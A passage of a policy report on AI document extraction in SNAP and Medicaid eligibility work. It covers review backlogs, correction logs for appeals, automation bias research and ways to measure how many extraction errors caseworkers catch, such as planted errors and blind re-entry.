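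An agency can slow the growth of its backlog before hiring anyone by having staff clear the quick documents first. Suppose 400 of the 600 documents need a two-minute look at the image, and the other 200 need 20 minutes of phone calls and research. The average is still eight minutes. Staff can clear the quick ones in about 13 hours and finish 140 of the others in the remaining 47. The agency is still 20 hours short, but 60 documents join the backlog each day instead of 150.

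These shares are assumptions, and neither CHAI guide includes a measured deferral rate or backlog. CHAI recommends testing whether call centers and staff can cope before expanding a system. A pilot should therefore record how many documents the software defers and how long each takes. A vendor can make its software look more accurate by deferring more documents, so an agency that measures only accuracy could buy a product that defers more documents than its staff can review.

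### Priority, provisional approval and continued benefits

CHAI suggests moving urgent cases forward, such as those involving pregnancy or surgery, and its enrollment guide adds cases close to a deadline. SNAP agencies need to put expedited households first regardless. Because prioritizing cases doesn't add staff hours, newer urgent cases can keep displacing an ordinary one until it is about to miss its own deadline, so the agency should also set a maximum wait for every document.

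Provisional approval lets a Medicaid agency enroll new applicants based on the income they report and verify it afterward. The agency can't do this at renewal, or once it has received data that conflicts with the applicant's figure and indicates that they don't qualify. The adult in the example would have to wait because the state has already seen the $2,300. If the only problem were an unreadable stub and the state hadn't yet checked its databases, it could enroll her that day. If the later check showed that she earns too much, the state would have to follow the usual steps for ending coverage.

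Outside expedited service, SNAP's options are narrower. If a state chooses to verify an expense but can't do so within 30 days, it approves an otherwise eligible household without that deduction. For the household of three in the previous section, an unreadable rent receipt could remove the whole $434.50 shelter deduction and cut the benefit from $539 to $408. The agency raises the benefit once it has the proof. If it didn't give the household enough time to verify the expense, it also owes the household the difference, starting from the month of application.

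People who already receive benefits need protection from a cut while a value is in doubt. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), a SNAP notice must explain the proposed action and the reason for it in plain language, and a household that requests a hearing in time can ask to keep its benefits in the meantime. If the household loses, it may have to repay the difference. It is safer for everyone if the agency resolves the doubt before sending the notice.

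CMS's *Implementation of “Eligibility Redeterminations,” Section 71107* (2026) reminds states that they generally must finish each Medicaid renewal by the end of the person's eligibility period. Because many adults have renewals every six months, a long backlog could run into the next round.

### Lighter review when the result favors the applicant

Staff don't need to resolve every deferred value. Suppose a Medicaid applicant reports $1,500 a month, the wage database shows $1,400, and the software can't read the uploaded stub. Both figures are below the limit, so the state must treat the income as verified. If a quarter of the 600 deferred documents were like this, skipping them would save 20 hours a day and close the staffing gap in the example. Stanford Health Policy describes a similar division of work, in which AI approves clear cases and staff handle the uncertain ones.

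The objection to lighter review for approvals is that it will let ineligible people through. Caseworkers who look closely only at unfavorable results will miss errors in applicants' favor, which cost the public money. Applicants could also learn that a blurred pay stub gets less scrutiny than a clear one. Mello and Nagireddy expect predictive AI to force states to decide whether to prioritize avoiding wrongful removals or avoiding federal enforcement under fraud rules for keeping ineligible people enrolled.

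The objection is weaker when the approval rests on independent evidence. In the example, the state relies on the wage database and the applicant's statement, not on the unreadable stub. She might have an unreported cash job, but the stub wouldn't show that either. The state can also fully review a random one in 20 of these approvals. That would take about an hour a day for the 150 documents, and would show whether people were taking advantage of the lighter review.

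The objection is much stronger in SNAP because a favorable pay figure can still cause an overpayment. A caseworker should therefore resolve every deferred pay figure that could change the benefit.

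## Recording corrections and keeping evidence for appeals

When a caseworker types $900 over a misread pay figure, the case system may keep only the $900. If it does, nobody can later tell whether the software extracted $900, $742 or nothing. The agency needs a record that lets a supervisor, auditor, hearing officer or applicant reconstruct what the software extracted, what the worker saw, what the worker changed and why, and which value the eligibility rules used.

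### A sample entry

Take the household of three for which the software extracted the net pay of $742 instead of the gross pay of $900. After a caseworker corrects the figure, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Document and page | Pay stub, pay date October 16, 2026, page 1, with a link to the image | Required (the document); good practice (page and link) |
| Extracted value | Gross pay: $742.00 | CHAI |
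| Confidence score | 96% | Good practice |
| Model and rule version | Document reader 4.2; SNAP rules effective October 1, 2026 | CHAI |
| What the worker saw | The whole page, with the extracted value hidden until the worker typed one | Good practice |
| Final value | Gross pay: $900.00 | Required |
| Reason code | Wrong line: net pay taken as gross pay | CHAI |
| Worker | Employee 2217 | Good practice |
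| Time of correction | October 22, 2026, 10:42 a.m. | Good practice |
| Value the rules used | $900.00, in the calculation at 10:45 a.m. | Required |
| Effect on the determination | Monthly earnings up from $1,595.30 to $1,935.00; benefit down from $661 to $539 | Good practice |

Medicaid has the most detailed record-keeping requirements. Under the eCFR's *State Organization and General Administration*, a state must keep the date and basis of each determination, along with all the documents and other evidence that support it. It must also keep evidence that an electronic data source returned nothing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Case documentation* requires the agency to put this information in each person's case record. SNAP's certification regulation requires case files detailed enough for a reviewer to judge whether a determination was reasonable and accurate.

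The Medicaid requirements come from CMS (2024), which replaced recordkeeping rules last updated in 1986 and named insufficient documentation as a leading cause of eligibility-related improper payments. Congress blocked other parts of the regulation in 2025 but left the recordkeeping provisions in force, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Medicaid Eligibility and Enrollment Rules Lay Framework for Program Improvements*.

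None of these rules clearly requires an agency to keep a wrong value that a worker has replaced, since the wrong value ($742) doesn't support a determination based on the corrected one ($900). The better argument for keeping it is that the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, when approving AI in SNAP, wants states to explain how they will audit the tool's individual actions to support an appeal. A state can't audit a reading that it has overwritten. CHAI also recommends a complete audit trail of inputs, model or rule version, outputs, overrides and human decisions.

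### Adding entries without overwriting

Each correction should add an entry and leave the earlier ones unchanged. If a second worker finds overtime on another page, or the applicant corrects the figure at an interview, the record gains a new entry with the value, author, time and reason.

The record also has to link each calculation to the value it used. Suppose the rules engine runs overnight using pay of $742, and a caseworker corrects the figure to $900 the next morning. Unless someone reruns the calculation, the screen will show the correct pay, but the household's benefit will still be based on $742. A log that stores only the latest value would hide this mistake.

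Reason codes should separate misreadings from changes in the facts. A caseworker who replaces $900 with $600 because the employer has cut the earner's hours hasn't found an extraction error. If that change and the correction of a misread amount both carry the code "income updated", the agency can't tell which one to send to the vendor. A short list would cover most cases: wrong character, wrong line, wrong date, wrong person, outdated document and changed circumstances.

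### Why acceptances belong in the log

If the log contains only overrides, it has no entry for the household whose $614.00 pay stub the AI read as $814.00, because no reviewer changed the figure. The agency then can't distinguish between three explanations for the error that call for different remedies.

| What happened | What to fix |
|---|---|
| The confidence score passed the cut-off, so nobody checked the field | The cut-off |
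| A worker clicked "confirm all" without opening the image | The screen, the workload or the training |
| A worker opened a blurred image and read the digit wrongly too | The rule for deferring unclear values |

An acceptance entry should identify the person or automatic rule that accepted the value and show whether the document image was open at the time. If the image was closed, nobody compared the value with the document at that moment, though an open image doesn't prove that anyone read it. If one click confirms 20 fields, the log should record one click, not 20 separate checks.

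Recording every field a reviewer checks, including those accepted unchanged, takes little storage. A thousand applications with 20 fields each produce 20,000 entries, which at one kilobyte per entry come to 20 megabytes, about the size of a handful of phone photos. The agency also needs the acceptances to calculate an override rate, because 50 corrections could come from 500 checked fields or 50,000.

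### From the notice to the hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not end a person's welfare payments before offering a hearing. Constitutional due process required timely notice with reasons, and a chance to appear in person, present evidence and cross-examine adverse witnesses. It also required an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing. Federal regulations require Medicaid hearings to meet the *Goldberg* standards. The case concerned people already receiving welfare, but Medicaid and SNAP regulations also entitle rejected applicants to a hearing.

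A Medicaid notice must clearly state the specific reasons for the action and the regulations that support it. To avoid being vague like Indiana's coded notices, the notice could explain that the agency counted $1,750.10 a month, based on two-week gross pay of $814.00 from the uploaded pay stub.

The federal list of what a Medicaid notice must contain doesn't expressly include the source document or the use of software. CHAI recommends explaining the data sources, anything missing or inconsistent, and the human rationale for the decision. It also suggests using AI to draft notices. A caseworker should compare each draft with the log to make sure it gives the real reason.

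Under *7 CFR § 273.15* (2025), a SNAP household normally has 90 days to request a hearing about an agency's action. It can also dispute its current benefit at any time during its approval period, so the household with the $814.00 error could still appeal in the fifth month. If a household asks, the agency must provide the specific materials it needs to decide whether to appeal, free of charge. For the household with the $814.00 error, those should include the stub and the log entry.

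Before a state hearing, the agency may offer an informal conference, where a supervisor could compare the extracted data with the source document and correct the case that day. The conference can't delay or replace the hearing. The agency must normally hold the hearing and issue a decision within 60 days of the hearing request. The hearing official can't be the caseworker's immediate supervisor or anyone directly involved in the disputed decision.

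At the hearing, the household can submit the original stub and ask the caseworker whether she opened the image. It can't cross-examine the software, so someone from the agency should be able to explain the log. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) warn that hearing officers often defer to algorithmic systems or lack the means to reach a different decision. In a dispute over a pay figure, the officer can reach a different decision by reading the stub, which is better evidence of what it shows than the software's 96% confidence score.

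It is less clear whether the household has a right to the whole log. SNAP rules give households access to the relevant parts of the case file and the records the agency will use at the hearing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedural rights of the applicant or beneficiary* (2016) gives people similar access in Medicaid. An agency could argue that a log on a vendor's server isn't part of the case file. The household could answer that the log shows the basis for its benefit and that it needs the log to prepare for the hearing. The agency could avoid this dispute by storing the log entries in the case file from the start.

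If a household wins a state hearing, the higher benefit must generally reach its account within 10 days of the decision, and the state must restore the benefits the household lost. When a household appeals a cut in time to keep its old benefit, the agency must assume the household wants to keep it unless the household clearly declines.

A log of corrections is particularly important before an agency accuses someone of fraud. Medicaid agencies can shorten the usual 10 days' notice to five if they have facts indicating probable fraud, but they must verify those facts through secondary sources if possible. If an applicant reports $614 and the software extracts $814 from the pay stub, a worker should check the stub before treating the difference as a sign of probable fraud.

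### Correcting other cases with the same fault

An appeal corrects one household's benefit, but the same extraction error may affect many others. Suppose caseworkers override 12 pay figures in a month with the code "wrong line: net pay taken as gross pay". All 12 stubs came from one payroll company and were read by version 4.2 of the software. The agency searches the log and finds 400 more stubs from that company that the same version read and nobody corrected. At two minutes each, staff can recheck them in about 13 hours. The agency can find these stubs only because its log includes readings that nobody overrode.

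Suppose staff find that 20 households were each overpaid $122 a month for three months, or $7,320 in all. The agency must send each household a notice before reducing its benefit, and each can appeal. If the error had instead caused underpayments, the agency would owe the households money and shouldn't wait for them to notice the error.

Group hearings would do little to help, because SNAP and Medicaid agencies can combine cases only when the sole dispute is about law or policy. Households that each dispute a figure on their own pay stub raise separate questions of fact. It can also be hard to tell who was affected by an error. Tennessee's Medicaid agency, for example, couldn't identify everyone whose records it had merged with another family's. A log that links each value to its source document and the software version that extracted it would let an agency find the people affected by an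 extraction error.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff correct recurring faults in the system itself, so that front-line workers don't have to fix them case by case. They also want agencies to notify people who may have been affected, including by mail. CHAI calls for written procedures that cover notification, corrective action and rapid reinstatement. For people who have lost Medicaid coverage, reinstatement should come first, because they may be putting off care while the agency investigates.

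### Confidentiality, retention and private data

Agencies sometimes refuse to release information about an AI system because they consider it protected intellectual property, according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban. That is a poor reason to withhold an extraction log, because the sample entry contains no source code or training data, and an applicant can show that $814.00 is wrong without knowing how the model works. The contract should give the agency ownership of the entries and let it disclose them in appeals. The agency should also get its own copy of the entries, because the vendor may retire version 4.2 before a hearing.

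Under the Code of Federal Regulations, SNAP hearing officials can't consider confidential material that the household has no opportunity to contest. So if a vendor won't let the household see a fraud score, the agency shouldn't be able to rely on that score at the hearing.

The same problem arises with government data. Connecticut tells staff not to release information from the Income and Eligibility Verification System (IEVS), which matches cases with outside records, or the names of people who provided information without the household's knowledge. If Connecticut withholds a wage match, the federal rule implies that it needs other evidence of the wages, such as a pay stub or a statement from the employer. According to the CalFresh Guide's *Specific rights a household has in a fair hearing*, California counties can withhold documents they consider privileged, but a household can see a fraud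 investigator's report if the county uses it to take administrative action against the household. The county can still protect an informant's identity.

Evidence needed for an appeal can be lost if records are deleted too soon. A SNAP household that requests a hearing on day 85 may not get a decision until day 145, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days could erase the relevant entry during the appeal. Medicaid agencies must keep records while a case is active and for at least three years afterward. If someone has coverage from 2026 to 2034, the agency must keep the evidence behind the first determination until at least 2037. The state must keep some records longer if it may seek repayment from the person's estate. SNAP has a separate retention rule, so an agency that uses one record for both programs should follow whichever period ends later.

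Long retention creates a privacy risk because pay stubs can contain Social Security and bank account numbers. CHAI calls for both complete audit trails and limits on how long agencies keep data. An agency can do both by keeping one protected copy of the image and linking each log entry to it. Reason codes are also safer than free-text notes, in which a worker might mention an illness or family dispute unrelated to the correction. People who analyse recurring faults rarely need names, so the agency can give them entries without identifying details and record who opens the full versions.

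### Override counts and discipline

Managers can also use the log to see how often each caseworker disagrees with the software, but raw counts are a poor basis for judging caseworkers. If the software misreads 1% of printed pay stubs and 15% of handwritten ones, and two caseworkers review the same number of stubs and catch every error, the one with more handwritten stubs will probably record more corrections.

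| | Printed stubs | Handwritten stubs | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker | 900 | 100 | 24 |
| Second caseworker | 500 | 500 | 80 |

The second caseworker overrides the software more than three times as often only because she handles more handwriting. If her manager treats the 80 overrides as a sign of slowness or resistance to the new system, she can improve her numbers by accepting wrong values. Rewarding high counts would be no better, since workers could make needless changes to raise them.

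Discipline could plausibly discourage corrections, though nobody appears to have measured this in benefits offices. Productivity targets could have the same effect. If accepting a value takes one click and correcting it takes a typed figure, a reason code and a supervisor's approval, a worker with a quota has a reason to accept it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies not to reward speed, and to improve the whole system using information about when and why staff intervene. They also recommend that senior staff investigate if overrides suddenly drop.

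Agencies still need to hold individual workers accountable, because careless checking can leave someone without food or medical care. A supervisor can do this fairly by rereading a random sample of each worker's documents, including the values the worker accepted, and counting the errors the worker missed or introduced. The agency should tell staff in advance that it will judge them on those results and that a correct override will never count against them. It can also remove the extra approval step for corrections, so that fixing a wrong value takes little more effort than accepting it.

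## How well reviewers catch machine errors

Checking AI-extracted data protects an applicant only if the caseworker notices when a value is wrong. In the most closely related experiments, people answered questions about SNAP rules with a chatbot's help or checked typed data against paper forms. The results give reason to doubt that having a person review the data is enough to catch errors.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

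In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions each about SNAP in California. The caseworkers, who had four years' experience on average, came from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that recur in SNAP's quality control data, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. At least two quality control experts confirmed each answer.

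Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside every question, typed out on the screen as if by a chatbot. Language models had written the suggestions beforehand, and the researchers controlled how many of the 45 suggestions each person saw were wrong, from none to 21.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
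| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions raised the average score, but individual wrong ones substantially reduced accuracy. Plausible wrong suggestions were available for 35 questions. Without help, caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most people could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

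The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Those in the bottom row of the table could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, but they averaged 76%. On hard questions, caseworkers who received only correct suggestions scored only 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it a bigger problem than trust in wrong suggestions, because chatbots are likely to improve.

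Both mistakes probably happened because the caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and agreement didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

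The experiment tested advice on rules, not checks by agency staff of whether a machine had read a document correctly. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, so they had to rely on memory to reject a suggestion. A caseworker checking gross pay can see the correct figure in the document image, which should make errors easier to catch. But errors are much rarer in extracted fields than in the suggestions given to the weaker chatbot groups, and someone who has just confirmed 50 correct values has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. It is unclear which difference matters more.

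The average gains are also a poor guide to document reading because they come from questions that few caseworkers could answer alone. In the 35-question comparison, a correct suggestion added 35 points and a wrong one took away 18, so suggestions helped overall if more than about a third of them were right. That threshold would be higher for a task caseworkers already do well. Most can read a printed pay figure without help, so filling it in for them adds little accuracy and is useful mainly for saving time. Suggestions saved almost no time in the experiment: the median was 37 seconds a question with them and 38 without.

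### Checking typed data against the original

Research on data entry comes closer to the reading check. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, deliberately introduced errors while typing in 20 data sheets. They then randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find and correct the errors using one of four methods:

- visual checking, in which the person compares the screen with the sheet
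- reading the data aloud with a partner
- reading the data aloud alone
- double entry, in which someone types the data a second time and the computer flags any differences

Double entry was the most accurate method, although it was slower than reading aloud alone. Reading aloud alone was more accurate than visual checking for one type of data. The usual reading check, in which a caseworker looks from the pay stub to the extracted fields and clicks "confirm", relies on visual checking, a weaker method.

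In double entry, people may make the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. Barchard and colleagues concluded that people should concentrate on matching the sheet, and suggested having a new person resolve differences. The same problem could arise with a pay stub. If a caseworker types $900 and the system warns that the software extracted $742, the quickest way to clear the warning is to change the $900. The system should reopen the image when this warning appears and have the caseworker identify the line the figure came from.

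In the experiment, students checked research data for planted typing errors, which may be easier or harder to find than AI errors. A typing error can produce a pay figure of $9,000, which looks wrong, while an AI might put net pay in the gross pay field, which looks plausible. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the checking methods rank than of the share of AI errors each would catch.

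### Automation bias among officials

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a caseworker doesn't look for overtime because the software flagged nothing. In a commission error, a person follows the system even though other evidence contradicts it. For example, a caseworker confirms $742 as gross pay even though the pay stub shows $900.

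Public officials can trust software too much in one setting and override it for bad reasons in another. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), a review of the research, describes London police officers who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often reject software's advice to release a defendant before trial. Several studies found that judges made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

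A 2022 article by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, which Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite, gives some reason to doubt that people defer to machines more than to other people. Participants in their experiments received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The first experiment compared predictions from an algorithm with predictions from a human expert and found no automation bias. In the second, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

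A benefits agency should check whether its reviewers miss more errors for some applicants than for others, as well as how many they miss overall. A caseworker who suspects some applicants of hiding income might accept a pay figure that is too high for them but question the same figure for someone else. The agency can test this with practice cases that contain the same extraction error and differ only in the applicant's name. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors under one set of names and 60% under another, the 70% average hides the fact that the second group is less protected from errors.

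### Can human review make a bad system look safe?

Green argues that governments should stop relying on human oversight as their main protection against faulty algorithms. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world, including laws and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he finds that most of the evidence contradicts it.

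He argues that the usual ways of making oversight meaningful don't work. Giving people the power to override the software helps little if they use that power badly. Explanations can make them trust a wrong output more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He also draws on an older observation that organizations adopt a system because it outperforms people at some task, then ask those same people to notice when it fails.

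His second objection would apply even if reviewers were fairly good at catching errors. An agency that wouldn't trust a tool to act alone can add a reviewer and then present the tool as safe. If harm follows, managers and vendors can blame the reviewer. Green cites the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

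Benefits agencies could easily repeat this pattern. If a household loses $103 a month because of a misread pay stub, the log contains the name of the employee who confirmed $814.00. It is less likely to contain the name of the manager who bought the software without testing it, or who set a quota that left no time to open the image.

Green would instead make the agency justify the tool in writing before using it, by showing that the task suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it as proposed. The agency would test people and the software together in a lab, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. The agency couldn't rely on human oversight without good evidence that it works.

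Green's first objection is weaker for checking data read from a document than for the systems he mostly discusses, because a caseworker can look up gross pay, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green cites an exception even among risk-scoring tools. An evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff were able to override many of its errors. His proposal would also let a trustworthy algorithm do most of the work on tasks that need little discretion. Copying a number from a printed pay stub fits that description, but deciding whether the number represents future income takes more discretion.

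Having a person review extracted fields can make untested software look acceptable. Even when the answer is in the source image, reviewers may not have time to find it.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, writing for two organizations that defend people's rights in benefits systems, accept much of this evidence but still support human review. They say that people often struggle to judge an algorithm's advice, even with training, and that oversight needs other safeguards. At one point they overstate the case by citing Green's article as evidence that human oversight improves outcomes, when it argues nearly the opposite. But they ask agencies to create the conditions under which review might work, so their recommendations don't depend on that claim.

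An agency should first decide whether to use an algorithm at all, with input from benefit recipients and front-line staff. If it goes ahead, it should specify whether reviewers can reject the output completely or only adjust it within limits. Staff time for review has to grow with the caseload, and an agency that can't provide that time over the long term should be extremely cautious about using an algorithm. Training should include real examples of wrong outputs. The agency must also be able to return to a fully human process if the software fails.

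They also suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favor when a lack of reviewers delays decisions. That would shift the consequences of understaffing from applicants to the agency. In SNAP, it could also leave households with overpayments to repay, so an agency would need to decide in advance who is responsible for that debt.

Both positions start by asking whether the agency should use the tool, and both call for monitoring afterward. They differ over what to do when nobody knows whether review works. Green would require the agency to prove that it works before using the tool. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban concede that research doesn't yet show what good training looks like, and would have agencies monitor and adjust as they go. For extraction software, Green's demand is reasonable because the test is easy to run. An agency can give 20 caseworkers a set of old pay stubs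 with known errors and see how many they find before any household depends on the result.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Once the system is running, the easiest measure of review to produce is the override rate, the share of reviewed fields that reviewers change. It is also among the easiest to misread. Suppose two offices each review 10,000 fields and correct 100 of them.

| | First office | Second office |
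|---|---|---|
| Fields the software got wrong | 110 | 400 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 300 |

Two offices can both have a 1% override rate even if one has good software and careful reviewers and the other has worse software and reviewers who miss three out of four errors. A manager who sees only that rate can't tell the offices apart, and a vendor could cite it as evidence of 99% accuracy in both.

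A high override rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers are catching errors, because an override can replace a correct value with a wrong one. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers reported rejecting about 30% of suggestions, with no clear difference between good and bad chatbots. An agency therefore has to recheck some overridden fields before counting them as caught errors.

Some official guidance encourages agencies to look for disagreement between reviewers and software. Green notes that data protection authorities in Britain and the European Union have warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. Looking for disagreement makes some sense for judgments about a person's needs or intentions. But if software reads 99.5% of printed pay dates correctly, careful reviewers should agree with it almost every time, and a target of 5% overrides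 would force them to change correct dates.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

To interpret the override rate, the agency needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can estimate this by replacing some correct values with wrong ones, without telling reviewers which, and counting how many they correct.

Suppose staff review 10,000 real fields in a month and correct 300, or 3%. During the same month they catch 150 of 200 planted errors, or 75%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, those 300 corrections represent three quarters of the software's errors:

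machine error rate = correction rate ÷ catch rate = 3% ÷ 0.75 = 4%

The software therefore got about 400 fields wrong, and reviewers missed about 100 of those errors, or 1% of all fields. With only 200 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 81% because of chance alone. The share of fields with missed errors could then be between 0.7% and 1.3%, even if every assumption holds.

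This estimate mainly assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose 100 of the 200 planted errors are misread digits, of which staff catch 90, and the other 100 are figures from the wrong line, of which they catch 60. The overall catch rate is still 75%. But if nearly all of the software's real errors come from the wrong line, the relevant rate is 60%. The machine error rate is then 5%, and 2% of fields contain an error that staff missed, twice the first estimate. The agency should therefore copy the planted errors from mistakes its own software has made, in roughly the same proportions, and report the catch rate for each kind.

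The calculation also assumes that every correction is right. If 50 of the 300 corrections replaced a good value with a bad one, reviewers caught only 250 real errors. At the same catch rate, the software made about 333 errors and reviewers missed about 83. With the 50 errors that reviewers introduced, about 133 fields are wrong after review, not 100.

Reviewers must also behave as they normally do. The agency should tell staff that it plants errors, since secret tests would damage trust, but knowing this may make reviewers more careful for a while. Planting too many errors has a similar effect because it makes errors more common than usual. If the software makes 400 errors in 10,000 real fields, planting 200 more raises the total by half. Spreading the planted errors over several months would disturb the work less but delay the results.

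No planted error can be allowed to reach a determination. The safest approach is to use copies of closed cases in a training system, where a missed error can't affect anyone's benefits. Reviewers may recognize such cases as tests, however, so some agencies might prefer to plant errors in live work. In that case, five safeguards are essential:

1. A person reads the document and confirms the correct value before anyone replaces it.
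2. The system stores the correct value separately and marks the case as part of a test.
3. The rules engine, data matches and notices can't use the case while it contains a planted error.
4. The system restores the correct value as soon as the reviewer finishes, whether or not the reviewer caught the error.
5. Someone confirms that the number of values restored equals the number planted before releasing the cases.

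The agency should leave urgent cases out of live tests, because even a short hold could delay food assistance. If it can't guarantee the third safeguard, it should use only copies.

Planted errors are better for judging the review process than for judging individual workers. A reviewer who normally catches 75% of errors has about a one in ten chance of missing at least three of five planted errors. A supervisor who disciplined everyone with that result would punish some ordinary reviewers for bad luck.

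### Blind re-entry, second readers and workload limits

If reviewers catch too few errors, the agency can change how they check, add another reviewer or give them more time. One such change is blind re-entry, a form of double entry in which the caseworker types the value from the document before seeing the one the software extracted. According to Green, one of the few promising ways to improve oversight is to ask people for a preliminary decision before showing them the algorithm's advice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong AI output influenced people less if they saw it after making their own judgment.

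To compare the options, take 10,000 fields that affect benefits, two on each of 5,000 documents, with 400 machine errors. An ordinary check catches 75%. The figures in the table rest on three further assumptions:

- With blind re-entry, the caseworker repeats the software's mistake in one case out of ten and resolves every mismatch correctly. Typing takes five seconds longer than confirming, and 500 mismatches take 30 seconds each.
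- A second reader rechecks a random 1,000 fields after the ordinary review, spends 35 seconds on each and catches 90% of the remaining errors in them.
- An extra 20 seconds per document raises the catch rate of the ordinary check to 85%.

| Method | Errors left | Extra staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 100 | none |
| Blind re-entry | 40 | 18 hours |
| Ordinary check, plus a second reader on 1,000 fields | 91 | 10 hours |
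| Ordinary check with more time per document | 60 | 28 hours |

On these assumptions, blind re-entry removes one extra error for every 18 minutes of work. That is worthwhile for gross pay, but not for a field that doesn't affect the benefit. The result depends heavily on how often caseworkers repeat the software's mistakes. If half of the software's errors come from pay stubs so confusingly laid out that caseworkers also choose the wrong line, blind re-entry would leave about 200 errors, twice the number assumed for the ordinary check. A pilot with planted errors would show whether that happens.

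Having a second reader check a sample of reviewed fields mainly measures how many errors the first reviewers missed. It corrects few errors directly, because the sample covers only some of the cases. If 1% of the reviewed fields are still wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten errors, which is enough to show that reviewers are missing errors but too few to compare individual offices. The second reader should work from the document without seeing the accepted value, or the same automation bias will affect the second reading. This method doesn't require putting false values into live cases, so it suits an agency that can't plant errors safely.

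Neither method works if the quota is unrealistic. Suppose a document with six fields takes 73 seconds to check properly. A caseworker who spends six hours a day on documents can then check about 295. A target of 400 leaves 54 seconds for each, so the caseworker has to skip some of the checking on most documents. The override rate may then fall, and a manager could mistake that for better software.

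Shorter sessions might help too, though the evidence is thin. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers answered faster as the 45 questions went on, possibly because of practice or fatigue. Accuracy fell slightly over the session for those without chatbot suggestions and rose slightly for those with them. An agency can find a workable limit for its own staff by randomly assigning some reviewers 200 documents a day and others 300, and planting the same kinds of errors in both groups' documents. If the software gets 4% of fields wrong and the catch rate falls from 75% to 60% at the higher workload, the share of fields with uncaught errors rises from 1% to 1.6%, or 60 more wrong values per 10,000 fields.
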